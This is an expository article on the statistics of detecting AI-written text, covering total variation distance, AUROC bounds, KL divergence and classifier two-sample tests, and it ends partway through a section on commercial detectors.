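# What the detectability of AI-written text shows about its distance from human writing

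## What it means to compare machine text with human text

Machine-text detection is the task of telling, from the words alone, whether a person or a computer program wrote a text. The programs that matter today are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Worry about misuse drove much of the research on detection. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) surveys phishing, disinformation, fraudulent reviews, academic dishonesty and spam as abuses that detection might help catch. Some teachers now run essays through detection programs to catch cheating.

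Detection can also measure how far machine text is from human text. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, treats text detection as this game in reverse, where the interrogator has a finished text and cannot ask questions. If no method can beat guessing, the machine's texts are statistically the same as the human ones, and if a simple program is right nearly every time, they are far apart. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, rated text generators by the lowest error rate anyone could achieve at predicting whether a sentence came from a human or a machine. They wanted a score that would catch what human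 judges miss, such as a model that copies good sentences from its training data and so looks excellent one sentence at a time.

The distance between machine and human text matters for AI safety because some proposals rely on an AI that behaves as people do. The reasoning is that a system that does only what a person would do in its place is about as dangerous as a person, and societies have long experience of handling that level of danger. If a program can reliably tell the system's writing from people's, the system does not behave exactly as people do. But the program's success rate alone does not show whether the difference is harmless, such as overusing certain adjectives, or could hurt someone.

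### How a language model produces a text

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest in shrinking amounts over thousands of other tokens.

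To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This random drawing is called sampling. The program stops when it draws a special token that marks the end, or when the text reaches a length limit.

These small steps fix a probability for every complete text. Suppose that after "participants" the model gives 10% to "slept", then 20% to "badly", then 50% to the end token. The chance that it completes the sentence as "participants slept badly" and stops there is 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 8 in 10,000. In general:

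P(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(end | w₁ … wₙ)

where the bar means "given that these tokens came before". A distribution is an assignment of probabilities to all possible outcomes, adding up to one, and here the outcomes are whole texts. Nobody could write the list out, but each run of the loop draws one text from it. There is a small catch, which the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) raise: most papers simply assume that the next-token probabilities add up to a proper distribution over finite texts. They need not, since the chance of stopping could shrink so fast that some texts would run on for ever. The length limit removes the problem in practice.

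Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing, because the unlikely tokens are so numerous that raw sampling picks a strange one fairly often. The rules for doing so are the sampling settings:

- Temperature raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5 this means squaring, so the odds of "participants" over "women" go from 8:6 to 64:36. Temperatures above 1 flatten the odds instead.
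- Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p.
- A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains.

With top-k set to 2, Barolo's example leaves "participants" at 57% and "women" at 43%, and every text that would have continued with another word now has probability zero. Top-k can also change which of two whole texts is more probable. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy model with a four-letter alphabet in which the text "ab" is more probable than "ba" under the raw probabilities but less probable with top-k. So "the model's writing" always means the writing of a model with particular settings and a particular prompt (the text that it starts from), because changing any of these changes the distribution.

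### People as a distribution

Nobody can directly measure such probabilities for a human population, but the same idea applies. If we choose a population and an occasion, such as everyone who reviewed papers for a particular conference last year, and pick one of their reviews at random, some texts are more likely to turn up than others. Schnell imagines two lotteries over all possible essays, one human and one AI, and calls their probabilities a thought experiment that nobody could hope to estimate exactly. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) likewise treats the "human language model" as hypothetical and unknown, and uses neural networks as a stand-in for it.

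Researchers therefore work with samples. They can have a model produce as many texts as they can pay for, but for human text they rely on what people have already written. The human texts they compare with a model's output are called the reference corpus. For example, in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assembled 18 datasets from eight domains, including news, medicine, legislation and user reviews. They used only datasets from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid including machine text.

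It also helps if the human and machine texts respond to the same request. To generate peer reviews for comparison with human ones, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used the instructions that conferences had given their human reviewers as prompts. Without such matching, a difference that a detector finds may come from the assignment rather than the author. Even a well-matched corpus represents only the people whose writing it contains. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an examination and a novelist on a fifteenth draft are hardly sampling from the same distribution.

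### Base models and post-training

Developers make a language model in stages that have different aims. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually followed. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If the prompt is a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

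Post-training is all training after pre-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model is trained on the same next-token prediction task, using example requests paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 such demonstrations. Developers now often use millions, including synthetic ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) commonly follows. People rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The rankings can come from a small group of people. InstructGPT's developers, for example, relied on about 40 labellers, most of them English-speaking (Türkoğlu,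 2026, *Large Language Models*).

RLHF changes the target of training in a way that matters for comparisons with human writing. Pre-training pushes the model's distribution towards text as people write it, whereas RLHF pushes it towards answers that people like to receive, and there is no particular reason why the two should be the same.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is any procedure that takes a text and returns a score for how likely it is to be machine-written. It might be a neural network trained on labelled examples, a formula applied to a language model's probabilities, or a count of how often the word "intricate" appears. To classify texts, someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags.

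Suppose a detector scores ten human texts and ten machine texts from 0 to 100:

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 55, 70 |
| Machine | 35, 45, 50, 60, 65, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 |

The scores overlap in the middle, so every threshold involves some compromise:

| Flag texts above | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 42 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
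| 72 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the detector's performance without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Here, the machine text scores higher in 91 of the 10 × 10 = 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.91. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every machine text above every human text gets 1. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because the detector has the order backwards and its scores can be reversed.

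One unusual human text can leave a detector with a fairly high AUROC but poor error rates. If the human text that scored 70 scored 97 instead, the AUROC would fall only to 0.86, but any threshold high enough to avoid flagging all ten human texts would also lie above every machine text, so the detector would detect none of them. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for testing detectors, reports that real detectors can also keep a respectable AUROC while their true-positive rate is close to zero at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts. It therefore uses the true-positive rate at that threshold as its main figure. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate takes at least hundreds of human texts, so the ten in this example are too few. A detector with the altered scores would be useless to a teacher who must not accuse an innocent student, though an AUROC of 0.86 still indicates a sizeable difference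 between the two sets of texts.

Detectability is how well the best available detector separates a given model's texts from a given reference corpus. A claim that a model is "90% detectable" is incomplete unless it also specifies the human texts used for comparison.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A teacher who wants to know who wrote a particular text can trust a good detector less than its error rates suggest. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-generated, and a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and about 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half of the essays were AI-generated, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. How far a teacher can trust a flag therefore depends on how common AI-generated essays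 are in the group, which the teacher can't learn from the text itself. It also depends on what counts as "AI-written" when a student has written every sentence from a machine's outline or let a machine correct the grammar.

Most of these problems don't arise when the question is whether two collections differ. Researchers who generate the machine texts themselves, and take the human ones from before ChatGPT, know where each came from. No one is being accused, and weak evidence from many texts can be combined. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human texts and 4% of a model's texts. On an even mix of the two, labeling a text as machine-written whenever it contains the word, and as human otherwise, is right only 51% of the time. But in two collections of 10,000 texts each, the word appears in about 200 human texts and 400 machine texts, a gap more than eight times what chance would typically produce.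 A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. With enough text, it can detect differences that no reader would notice.

Liang and colleagues used the same accumulation to estimate how much of a collection came from machines. They treated the reviews sent to recent AI conferences as a mixture of the human and AI distributions, and looked for the proportions that best explained the adjectives in them. Without classifying individual reviews, they estimated that language models had substantially modified or produced between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

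A two-sample test can show that the collections differ but not how far apart they are, although people often use it to judge the distance. In the example of the word, the test leaves no serious doubt that the collections differ, but the difference the word reveals is slight. A bigger sample would make the result more certain without widening the gap. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the collections are alike because a test finds no difference, since the sample may have been too small or the detector too poor to find one.

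A measure of the gap between machine and human text should not grow merely because someone collected more texts. AUROC meets this requirement, and so does total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Both still depend on how much writing counts as one text. The best possible detector does at least as well with a whole essay as with only the opening sentence, since it can ignore the rest, so a distance between sentences and a distance between essays are not directly comparable, even when the writers and the model are the same.

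## What a detector's success rate says about the distance

Total variation distance (TV) fixes the error rate of the best detector that could possibly exist. Write H for the human distribution over texts and M for the machine's. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, puts the definition in symbols:

TV(H, M) = the largest value of |M(A) − H(A)| over all sets of texts A

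M(A) is the chance that a random machine text belongs to the set A, and H(A) is the same chance for a human text. Suppose that only four texts were possible:

| Text | Human probability | Machine probability | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The machine writes either text 3 or text 4 in 70% of cases, and people do so in 30%. No other set of texts has a bigger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.4.

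Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether a person or the machine writes, and that a detector knows the whole table. Its best policy is to name whichever source gives the text the higher probability, and it errs when the other source wrote the text. For text 1 that happens with probability ½ × 0.1, and over all four texts the total is ½ × 0.6 = 0.3. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two distributions. Overlap and TV always add up to one, because the machine's probabilities consist of a part that it shares with people and an excess over people, and the excess is the largest gap. Schnell derives the general result in this way:

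lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

At a TV of 0, the best detector is a coin toss, and error-free detection needs a TV of 1.

### From error rates to a distance

Nobody knows the real table, but a working detector supplies part of the answer. At any threshold it flags some set of texts. Its true-positive rate is M(A) for that set and its false-positive rate is H(A), so the difference between them is the gap on one particular set, and it cannot exceed the largest gap:

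true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

If a detector flags 99% of machine texts and 1% of human texts, TV is therefore at least 0.98. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing how the detector works or how probable any text is. For a detector with accuracy a on an even mix of human and machine texts, Garland writes the same bound as TV ≥ 2a − 1, so 80% accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.6. The bound applies to a detector's true rates, so these should be estimated on many texts that weren't used to train it.

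The bound also limits which detectors are possible. A detector can catch 90% of machine essays while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.89.

Many papers report only AUROC, for which there is a similar bound. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

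AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof is short. The true-positive rate can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. On the plot whose area AUROC measures, these limits rule out a triangle in the top left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area left over is 1 − ½(1 − TV)², which is the bound written differently. Solving for TV gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

If the detector is the best one possible, its AUROC also gives an upper bound on TV. Its ROC curve passes through a point where the true and false positive rates differ by exactly TV, and it never falls below the straight lines from that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The AUROC is therefore at least ½ + TV/2, so TV is at most 2 × AUROC − 1.

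| AUROC | TV is at least | TV is at most, if no better detector exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The range is fairly wide because AUROC depends on the whole curve and TV on a single point of it. In the four-text example, the best detector has an AUROC of 0.75, below the theorem's limit of 0.82 at a TV of 0.4. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) mistakenly assume in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the best detector always reaches this limit. The best detector always has the lowest total error, but its AUROC can be below the limit.

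### Why failure proves less than success

A real detector can only give a lower bound on the TV between human and AI-written text. If it succeeds, it has identified a set of texts on which the distributions differ, and later results can't change that. But a detector may fail because it tests the wrong sets. For example, one that only counts commas would do no better than chance on a model that uses commas as people do, even if the model's vocabulary were odd. Garland makes this point about classifiers that score near 50%, whose failure is evidence of a small TV only if there is reason to think they are close to the best possible.

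The distance can even be close to its maximum while every practical detector misses it. Computers usually sample tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long series of numbers that look random. With a 64-bit seed, a model can write at most 2⁶⁴ different texts from one prompt, about 18 quintillion. That is a tiny fraction of all possible pages, and a person is extremely unlikely to write one of them. Checking whether a page is in this set would therefore separate the two sources almost perfectly, so TV is close to 1. But a detector would have to try the seeds one by one to do that check.

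Sadasivan and colleagues respond by defining a computational TV, which takes the largest gap only over tests that a program can carry out in a reasonable time. They show that with a good pseudorandom generator, the computational TV is at most negligibly larger than the TV of truly random sampling. This distance is the relevant one, since it doesn't matter here whether a model differs from people only through its random seeds. The lower bounds from real detectors also apply to it, because a detector that someone has run is a test that a program can carry out in a reasonable time.

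### How evidence grows with more text

The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues applies to any input the detector receives, whether a sentence or a thousand posts from one account. Chakraborty and colleagues studied how TV changes as the detector receives more texts from the same source, using a suspected Twitter bot as their example.

Their proof relies on counting. Suppose that machine texts fall into some set 10 percentage points more often than human texts do, so that TV is 0.1 for a single text. Take n texts from one source and count how many fall into the set. The expected count is 0.1 × n higher for the machine, while the random variation in either count grows only in proportion to √n. The difference in expected counts is much larger than the random variation once n is well above 100, or in general well above 1/TV². A threshold halfway between the two expected counts has an error rate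 of at most e^(−n × TV²/2) on each side. With 1,000 texts this bound is 0.7%, so a difference that barely helps to classify one post is enough to classify an account with that many.

Chakraborty and colleagues state their theorem as though detection required on the order of 1/TV² texts, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. Some differences of the same size can be detected with far fewer. If a model put a phrase that no person ever uses into 10% of its texts, TV would again be 0.1, yet there would be a 99% chance of finding the phrase in 44 of its texts.

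Evidence also accumulates within a single text. KL divergence is a convenient measure of it because it adds up across independent tokens. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same text, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. Pinsker's inequality limits TV to the square root of half the KL divergence, so TV for a single token is then at most about 0.07, and the best possible guess about who wrote that token is right at most about 53.5% of the time.

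The best score for a whole text is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of M(text)/H(text). If the tokens are independent, each one adds 0.01 to this score on average in machine text and subtracts about 0.01 in human text. For two distributions this close, the variance per token is about twice the average, or 0.02. If the total is also roughly normal (bell-shaped), then after n tokens at D nats each the machine scores centre on nD and the human scores on −nD, both with variance 2nD. The difference between a random machine score and a random human score has mean 2nD and standard deviation 2√(nD). AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

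AUROC = Φ(√(nD))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At 50 tokens nD is 0.5 and AUROC is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. At 500 tokens nD is 5 and AUROC is Φ(2.24), or 0.99. The same assumptions give TV as 2Φ(√(nD/2)) − 1:

| Tokens | AUROC | TV | Best accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 76% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 84% |
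| 500 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 99% |

In 50 tosses, the fair coin averages 25 heads and the biased one 28.5, each with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the fair coin often gets more heads. In 500 tosses, the averages are 250 and 285, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the biased coin nearly always gets more. The AUROCs calculated from these counts are 0.76 and 0.99, which match the earlier figures.

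Near-perfect detection of documents can therefore come from a tiny difference per token. An AUROC of 0.99 means little without the length of the texts. Under the same assumptions, an ideal detector's AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of about 0.011 nats per token if the texts are 500 tokens long, and ten times that if they are 50 tokens long.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how extra text affects detection by comparing news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs with machine continuations. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it saw two texts from the same source instead of one. The normal model predicts a rise to only about 81% when the evidence doubles. Training on pairs rather than single texts may have contributed to the larger gain by improving the classifier itself. Their other estimate, in which the best possible AUROC rises from 58% for single words to 97% for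 six-word sequences, is less trustworthy. Six-word sequences rarely repeat among 500 human and 500 machine passages, so their counts would differ greatly even between two sets of human texts.

### The link to how well a model predicts text

In *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) connected the difference per token to the quantity that pre-training minimizes. For a fixed false-positive rate and independent tokens, the best detector's chance of missing a machine text shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence per token from human to machine text. And D is a difference between two other quantities:

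D = cross-entropy − entropy

Cross-entropy is the model's average surprise per token of human text, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token. Entropy is the average surprise of a predictor that matched the human distribution exactly. A model that predicts human text better is therefore harder to detect, at least when it samples from its raw probabilities.

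The entropy of human writing is unknown, so a model's distance from human writing can't be calculated from its cross-entropy alone. But the entropy cancels when two models are compared on the same human texts, which leaves the difference between their distances. If a new model's cross-entropy is 0.05 nats per token lower than an old model's, the old model must be at least 0.05 nats per token away from those texts, because the new model's distance can't be less than zero.

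*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that detection will work only temporarily, because TV must go to zero as training pushes KL divergence towards zero. That is true, but the KL divergence must be measured over the whole text. For 500 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the inequality gives an upper bound of 1.58 on TV, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. To guarantee a TV below 0.1 at that length, the difference per token would have to fall to 0.00004 nats. Models could therefore improve a great deal and still be easy to detect in documents of ordinary length.

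### What independence leaves out

Words in real texts depend on the words before them. The log-likelihood ratio is still a sum over tokens, as long as each token's probabilities take account of the preceding text, and its average is still the number of tokens times the average difference per token. But the assumption about how the ratio varies from one text to the next may no longer hold.

Suppose that nine in ten of a model's texts are exactly like human ones, and that the rest each contain about 50 nats of evidence. Over 500 tokens the average is still roughly 0.01 nats per token, but the best possible AUROC is 0.55 instead of 0.99, because most of the model's texts can't be told apart from human ones. Extra length can also fail to help. If a model differed from people only in the opening sentence of an essay, the rest would add no evidence. Schnell notes that longer texts drive the best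 detector's error to zero only under further assumptions.

The limit that Varshney and colleagues derive by treating tokens as independent does not in general hold for real text, although they say that independence only makes detection easier. A model could use every word exactly as often as people do but put the words in the wrong order. A detector that treats tokens as independent would miss this, though any reader would notice it at once.

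Researchers have replaced independence with weaker conditions. Varshney and colleagues assume that language is ergodic, meaning that averages over one very long text match averages over many texts. The long-run KL divergence per token then takes the place of D. Chakraborty and colleagues group sentences into topics and let sentences within a topic depend on each other, which raises the number of samples needed. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) uses a version of the central limit theorem for sequences in which each term depends on earlier ones, and Zhou and colleagues require the variance to stabilize as the text gets longer.

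Some evidence suggests that long texts behave regularly. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that a model's average surprise at its own long texts converges to the average entropy of its next-token distributions, without assuming that the text's statistics stay constant. The proof does not cover human writing. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports no significant departure from a normal distribution in one detector's scores on human and model text, across three pairings of a dataset with a model. In a separate comparison, however, the theoretical variance was two to nine times the observed variance. The bell shape in the 0.01-nat example is therefore more believable than its exact width, and the figures in the table are illustrations, not a way to convert one published AUROC into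 another.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student for several essays on each assignment, and a person may write part of what a bot account posts. This problem matters less when researchers generate the machine texts themselves to measure a model's distance from human writing.

### The statistical Turing test

Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, also turn detection into a measure. They compare the error of the best classifier in some chosen family with the error of guessing:

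τ = 1 − (best classifier's error ÷ error of guessing)

With equal numbers of human and machine texts, guessing is wrong half the time. If the family contains every possible classifier, the best error is ½(1 − TV), and τ equals TV. With a smaller family, τ is a lower bound on TV. A model passes the test when τ is close to zero, but only for a stated context, which includes the kind of text, the human writers, the share of machine texts and the classifiers.

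τ is misleading when the shares are unequal. Helm and colleagues define guessing as naming each source at random in proportion to its share. If 1% of texts come from the machine, this guessing is wrong about 2% of the time, while calling every text human is wrong only 1% of the time. So τ would be about 0.5 even for a machine that writes exactly as people do. TV avoids this problem because it does not depend on the shares.

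Helm and colleagues tested 100 human and 100 machine texts in each of four settings. One of their detectors scored each text by the average log-probability that GPT-2, a much older model, gave to its tokens. On Wikipedia introductions τ was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for GPT-4, and on answers to medical questions it was 0.60 and 0.31. They concluded that GPT-4's writing was more like people's than ChatGPT's was. That may be true, but the numbers are lower bounds from weak detectors, and the GPT-2 score may have missed more of the patterns in GPT-4's writing than in ChatGPT's. They attributed the low scores on medical answers to how slowly medical language changes, but length could explain them just as well. The medical answers were short statements of what a study found, whereas the prompts for the Wikipedia introductions asked for 200 words.

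## Training a classifier as a statistical test

A lower bound on total variation distance (TV) is only as good as the detector that supplies it. Researchers who want a better bound can train a new detector on the two collections they are comparing. If it then beats guessing on texts it has never processed, the collections differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turned this idea into a general procedure, the classifier two-sample test (C2ST). For text, it has five steps:

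1. Label every human text 0 and every machine text 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the texts and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set. For any text, it returns an estimate of the probability that the label is 1.
4. Apply the classifier to the test set and count how often its estimate falls on the correct side of ½. The share of correct answers is the test statistic.
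5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if both collections came from the same distribution.

The test set has to be separate because a flexible classifier can memorize its training texts and label them all correctly, even if the labels are random. Memorizing doesn't help on new texts. If the two distributions are the same, the test labels are like coin tosses, and every classifier's accuracy on n test texts is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

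Suppose a classifier labels 55% of 1,000 test texts correctly. Under guessing, the standard deviation of the accuracy is √(1/4,000), about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% is about 3.2 standard deviations above chance. The p-value is about 0.0008.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula:

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

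Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus ½, and z depends on the significance level, the p-value below which the researchers declare a difference. At the usual 5% level, z is 1.645. With ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the power is Φ((1.58 − 0.82)/0.497) = Φ(1.53), or about 0.94.

The difference in this example is almost certainly real but small. An accuracy of 55% implies a TV of at least about 0.1, and anyone who used this classifier to judge single texts would be wrong 45% of the time. The same accuracy would be ten standard deviations above chance with 10,000 test texts, but only one with 100 (a p-value of 0.16). Researchers should therefore report both the p-value and the accuracy.

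The number of test texts needed for a power of 0.8 at the 5% level rises steeply as the accuracy approaches ½:

| True accuracy | Test texts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 52% | about 3,900 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

These figures assume independent texts. Ten passages by one novelist carry less evidence than one passage by each of ten novelists.

### Getting more out of a limited number of texts

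Researchers can't test a classifier on the texts that trained it, so they have to split a fixed collection, usually limited by the number of human texts, between training and testing. Training on more texts usually makes the classifier more accurate, which raises ε, but leaves fewer texts for testing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a simple classifier needs few training examples but misses complicated patterns, while a flexible one can find those patterns but needs more data.

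Accuracy also discards evidence, because it counts every answer equally, however sure the classifier was. For the model that puts a phrase no person ever uses into 10% of its texts, the best possible classifier gives a text with the phrase a probability of 1 of being machine-written. It gives any other text a probability of 0.47, and so labels it human. On an even mix it is right 55% of the time. With 50 human and 50 machine texts, that is one standard deviation above chance, which is weak evidence. But about five of the texts contain the phrase, all of them machine-written. If the labels were random, the chance that all five would be labeled machine-written would be about 0.03.

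Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, keep the probabilities instead of rounding them to a label. If the two collections are the same size, Bayes' theorem gives

M(text)/H(text) = p/(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the text is machine-written. Their statistic is the average logarithm of these odds over one of the collections. With exact probabilities it is the log-likelihood ratio, and a classical result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test at the same significance level has more power. The average also estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions. To get a p-value, they shuffle the labels many times and check how often the shuffled data give a larger value than the real data. In a simulation with normally distributed data, each of their tests had more power than the accuracy test built on the same kind of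 classifier.

The loss of power from using accuracy can be modest. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied two normal distributions that differ only in their means. They found that the power of a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy grows with sample size at the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor. By their formulas, this test needs about 2.5 times as many examples as the best test when the difference is slight.

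Tests that use a classifier's probabilities also need those probabilities to be accurate. Cai and colleagues' optimality proof assumes that the estimates approach the true values everywhere, a condition they call strong and artificial. A few texts about which the classifier is confidently wrong can ruin an average of log odds.

Poor probabilities can make accuracy misleading as well. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained a classifier on ChatGPT's answers to questions and applied it to a second collection, where the machine answers came from the small open model Mistral-7B. It gave the human answers an average score of 0.85, so it labelled most of them as machine-written and was right only 57% of the time. Yet its AUROC was 0.88, because it usually gave the machine answers even higher scores. The scores separated the texts fairly well, but the threshold for labelling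 a text as machine-written was too low.

### Differences that are not about the writing

A C2ST can detect any difference between two collections, including one that the researchers introduced by accident. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried it on papers from different subject areas of NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each comparison used between 138 and 394 test papers, and a small neural network always detected the difference between areas such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, although people wrote all of the papers. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy just because the two collections cover different topics.

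Classifiers can also often detect machine text by its length, because chatbots tend to write longer answers than people do. If nearly every machine answer has more than 150 words and nearly every human answer has fewer, a program that only counts words will classify nearly all of them correctly. Baidya and colleagues therefore matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of it. A test of whether the two distributions are identical should not match lengths, because a difference in length is a real difference between them. But length often depends on the instructions or on a limit that the researchers set, and in those cases it is not evidence about how a model chooses its words.

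Cutting the longer texts can give the classifier a new clue. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.5 times the length requested, so Epoch AI cut those passages back to the end of an earlier sentence. GPT-5.5's passages were then the only ones that stopped in mid-thought, so Epoch AI had to remove the last sentences of other passages too.

Formatting can also reveal the source of a text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) compared 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS from 2009 to 2018 with versions rewritten by language models. The human abstracts came from a database that uses straight quotation marks and writes carbon dioxide as CO(2), while the models produced curved quotation marks and proper subscripts, so a classifier could have told them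 apart by punctuation alone. Nakajima and Mizuno converted everything to the plainer style, which changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts. For the same reason, *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) removed headings, bullet points and openings such as "Certainly!" from its machine texts.

Pairing human and AI texts controls for topic and for much of the difference in length. For each of 12,000 human texts, Xia and colleagues had seven models write a counterpart on the same topic, with the human text's character count in the prompt. Nakajima and Mizuno had each model reduce a human abstract to a list of key points and then write a new abstract from the list. They kept each human abstract and its rewrites together in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier was not tested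 on papers whose content it had been trained on. Rewriting matches the texts closely, but it measures how a model expresses someone else's findings, which may differ from how it writes when it also generates the content.

A model's distribution depends on its prompt, so matching can't remove the prompt's influence. Xia and colleagues trained separate classifiers for six ways of prompting, from a bare request to several rounds in which the model criticized its own draft. The classifiers were nearly always right on texts produced in the same way as their training texts. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training prompt or only the test prompt included three human examples. It was as low as 57% when a classifier trained on scientific abstracts judged news articles. The near-perfect results came after the matching and cleaning, so they are good evidence of a difference in the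 writing, but much of what a classifier learns applies only to one kind of text or prompt.

### Commercial detectors and their audits

Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero also train classifiers on human and machine text, but they do so in advance, using many models and kinds of writing, for customers who want to judge texts of unknown origin. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes Pangram as a neural network trained on human texts and on machine texts made to match them closely. The company also finds human texts that the current version wrongly flags, adds them to the training data and trains again, a method called hard-negative mining.

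The same paper describes GPTZero as a neural classifier trained on text by people and by several models. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies across a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) notes that the product is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily check which description is right.

The vendors themselves claim false-positive rates below 1%, measured on benchmarks, as Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. Independent audits mostly support this for Pangram and GPTZero when people wrote the text unaided:

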